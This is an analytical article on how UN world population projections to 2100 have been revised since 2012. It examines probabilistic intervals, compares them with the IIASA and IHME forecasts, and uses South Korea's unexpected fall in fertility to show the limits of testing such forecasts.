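The jump in 2012 was the largest. MyNorthwest's *University of Washington researchers peg world population at 11 billion by 2100* (2013) put it at 800 million people, or 8 per cent, and attributed it to African birth rates. The Centre for Population attributes the downgrades since 2015 to fertility falling faster than the UN had expected. The fall between the 2017 and 2024 editions is a billion people, about two-thirds of it in Africa.

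China accounts for more of the change if the comparison starts in 2012. The 2012 edition projected about 1.1 billion people there in 2100, and the 2024 edition projects about 0.6 billion. That reduction equals about two-thirds of the net fall in the projected world total. According to the UN Population Division, fertility in Kenya, Niger, Nigeria, Uganda and Zambia fell slightly faster than the Division had expected a decade earlier. In Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Yemen, it fell more slowly than expected.

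The figure for 2050 has hardly changed in the same period. *World Population Won't Stabilize This Century After All* (Thomas, 2014) gave it as 9.6 billion, the same as the current projection. By contrast, the revisions since 2012 raised and then lowered the figure for the end of the century by more than the gap between the UN's and the Wittgenstein Centre's present totals.

### From 30 to 80 per cent in ten years

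In September 2014 Patrick Gerland of the UN Population Division, Adrian Raftery and colleagues published the UN's probabilistic projections in the *Science* paper "World Population Stabilization Unlikely This Century". They gave an 80 per cent interval of 9.6 to 12.3 billion people in 2100 and about a 30 per cent chance that growth would end before 2100. The interval for Africa was 3.5 to 5.1 billion, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Global population could top 12 billion by 2100*. In 2024 the UN put the chance that the population would peak this century at 80 per cent.

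The 2024 central figures, 10.2 billion for the world and 3.8 billion for Africa, fall within the 2014 intervals. The world figure is at roughly the 25th percentile of the 2014 distribution. This does not show that the 2014 interval was accurate, because the 2024 figure is also a projection.

A 6 per cent change in the total could move the probability of a peak so far because population is almost level at the end of the century in both editions. In 2100 it is growing by about 0.1 per cent a year in the 2012 edition and shrinking by about 0.1 per cent a year in the 2024 edition. If the standard deviation of that growth rate is 0.15 percentage points, moving the central value from +0.1 to −0.1 raises the chance that the population is shrinking in 2100 from 25 to 75 per cent. A small change in the fertility forecast is enough to move the central value that far.

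That explains the size of the swing but not why it came within ten years. If a model is right, its probabilities should usually change little while most of the forecast period is still to come. A 30 per cent chance of decline puts the central forecast of the growth rate in 2100 at 0.52 standard deviations above zero. If ten years of data settled a third of the variance, a generous assumption with more than 75 years left, an 80 per cent chance would require a central forecast 0.69 of the original standard deviations below zero, a shift of 1.21. The typical shift would be √(1/3), or 0.58, so this one was 2.1 times as large. By this rough calculation, if the 2014 model had been right, a downward shift of at least this size would have occurred in fewer than one case in 50.

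The UN's range for 2100 also narrowed as its central figure moved. The 80 per cent interval was 2.7 billion people wide in 2014 and is now about 1.6 billion. The variance has therefore fallen by nearly two-thirds in a decade, which new birth counts alone can't have caused.

The more likely explanation is that the model changed. Since 2014 the UN has lowered its long-run fertility level, moved to one-year steps and added a model of migration. The 30 per cent chance of a peak depended on the 2014 equations and settings being right, as the 80 per cent does on those of 2024. Neither figure allows for later revisions to the model. Allowing for other models would probably raise the estimated chance of a peak, because the central projections of the Wittgenstein Centre, IHME and Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick all peak before 2100.

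### IIASA's forecasts and IHME's

The probabilistic forecasts that Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov made at IIASA can now be tested, although only over a quarter of a century. Their 2001 forecast for 2025 had a median of 7.8 billion people and an 80 per cent interval from 7.2 to 8.5 billion. The actual population was about 8.2 billion, which is inside the interval but near the 80th percentile. About a third of the difference from the median comes from a starting population that now looks too low.

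The forecast's median path already looks too low for later decades. It peaked at 9 billion around 2070, according to Scientific American's *World Population Will Soar Higher Than Predicted*, whereas the UN's medium scenario passes 9 billion in the late 2030s. The forecast's estimate of about an 85 per cent chance that growth would end this century has held up better, and is far closer to the UN's present estimate of 80 per cent than the UN's own 2014 estimate was. The 1997 forecast gave a one-third chance that the population would double in the twenty-first century, which would require more than 12 billion people, a figure above the UN's 95 per cent interval.

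In 2014, IIASA and the UN publicly disagreed about how many people would be alive in 2100. IIASA (2014) projected 9.0 billion in its medium scenario, while the UN gave an interval of 9.6 to 12.3 billion. Lutz told National Geographic (2014) that the UN's assumption of a rise in Chinese fertility, then about 1.6 by his account, had "no scientific basis". He was right about China, where the TFR has since fallen to about 1, but the UN was closer on Africa. IIASA's central figure is now 9.9 billion and the UN's is 10.2 billion. The midpoint of their 2014 central figures, just under 10 billion, was closer to both of these than either 2014 figure was.

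IHME's 2020 forecast can be checked against only a few years of outcomes so far. It has global TFR falling from 2.37 in 2017 to 2.1 in 2034. Linear interpolation gives about 2.26 for 2024, close to the UN's estimate of 2.25. The match is encouraging but weak evidence of the forecast's accuracy, since other estimates of global TFR are as low as 2.2. The global figure also hides the large errors for Colombia and South Korea.

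### South Korea leaves the range

South Korea's total fertility rate (TFR) was about 1.2 in the early 2010s. From that starting point, the UN model's phase III formula gives a central forecast of 1.29 ten years later, using the ρ of 0.89 and the random-term standard deviation of 0.10 that Raftery and colleagues published in 2014, and today's average long-run level of 1.62. The random terms of two five-year steps combine to a standard deviation of 0.10 × √(1 + 0.89²), or 0.13, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.0 to 1.55. The TFR averaged about 0.8 in the early 2020s, below that interval, and fell to 0.72 in 2023.

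This is a reconstruction, and the UN treats South Korea as still in phase II, where the random terms follow a different rule. But even if fertility had been projected to stay at 1.2, the random terms would have to be 50 per cent larger for the interval to reach 0.8. About one country in 20 should fall outside a 95 per cent interval, so a single miss is weak evidence against the model. South Korea's miss is more troubling because fertility also fell in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, and the model had projected a rise in all four.

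### Tests of the intervals

Several teams have tested 80 per cent intervals on data they had left out of the models. The table gathers their results.

| What was forecast | Tested by | Years ahead | Outcomes inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's life expectancy | Raftery and colleagues | 10 | 82% |
| Net migration | Azose and Raftery | 5 | 91% |
| Net migration | Azose and Raftery | 30 | 77% |
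| Fertility of 22 regions, with correlated errors | Fosdick and Raftery | 20 | 75% |
| Fertility in Africa, UN curve | Susmann and Alkema | about 15 | 81% |

These results are good, but all of them come from people who helped build the UN's models. The last row also shows that a share close to 80 per cent can be misleading, because every miss was above the interval. Ciganda and colleagues, who did not work on the UN model, found too many misses below the interval in countries with moderately low fertility.

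Judging intervals by coverage alone also favours wide ones, so the researchers used the Winkler score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For an 80 per cent interval, the penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval. If the interval runs from 1.4 to 1.8 and the outcome is 1.3, the score is 0.4 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.4. Ciganda and colleagues found that their neural network's intervals scored slightly better than the UN model's.

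### Why fifteen good years say little about 2100

The long-run fertility level, the assumption that matters most for 2100, has little effect on projections in the first fifteen years. For a country with a TFR of 1.5, the phase III formula gives a TFR after fifteen years of 1.45 if the long-run level is 1.33 and 1.60 if it is 1.85, the two ends of the UN's interval. The gap of 0.15 is about one standard deviation of the random terms over that time, so it would be hard to tell from a single country's record which level is right. After 75 years the gap is 0.43.

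Testing many countries helps less than it seems to, because their errors are related. With a correlation of 0.11 between any two countries, the figure that Fosdick and Raftery estimated for pairs with nothing else in common, the average error of 144 countries is about as informative as the average of nine independent ones:

144 ÷ (1 + 143 × 0.11) = 8.6

If a country's error after fifteen years typically has a standard deviation of 0.3 children per woman, the average error over all 144 countries would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.1 (0.3 ÷ √8.6). A model that was 0.1 too high everywhere could therefore pass the test. An error of that size in long-run fertility outside sub-Saharan Africa changes the 2100 total by about 0.3 billion people.

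The tests also cover a period when most large countries were still moving from high to low fertility, the part of the process with the most data. By 2100 nearly all of them will have had low fertility for decades. The first UN probabilistic forecast will not be 75 years old until 2089, and even then there will be only one world total to compare it with. That total could show that an interval was too narrow to include it, but not that 80 per cent intervals contain the outcome 80 per cent of the time.
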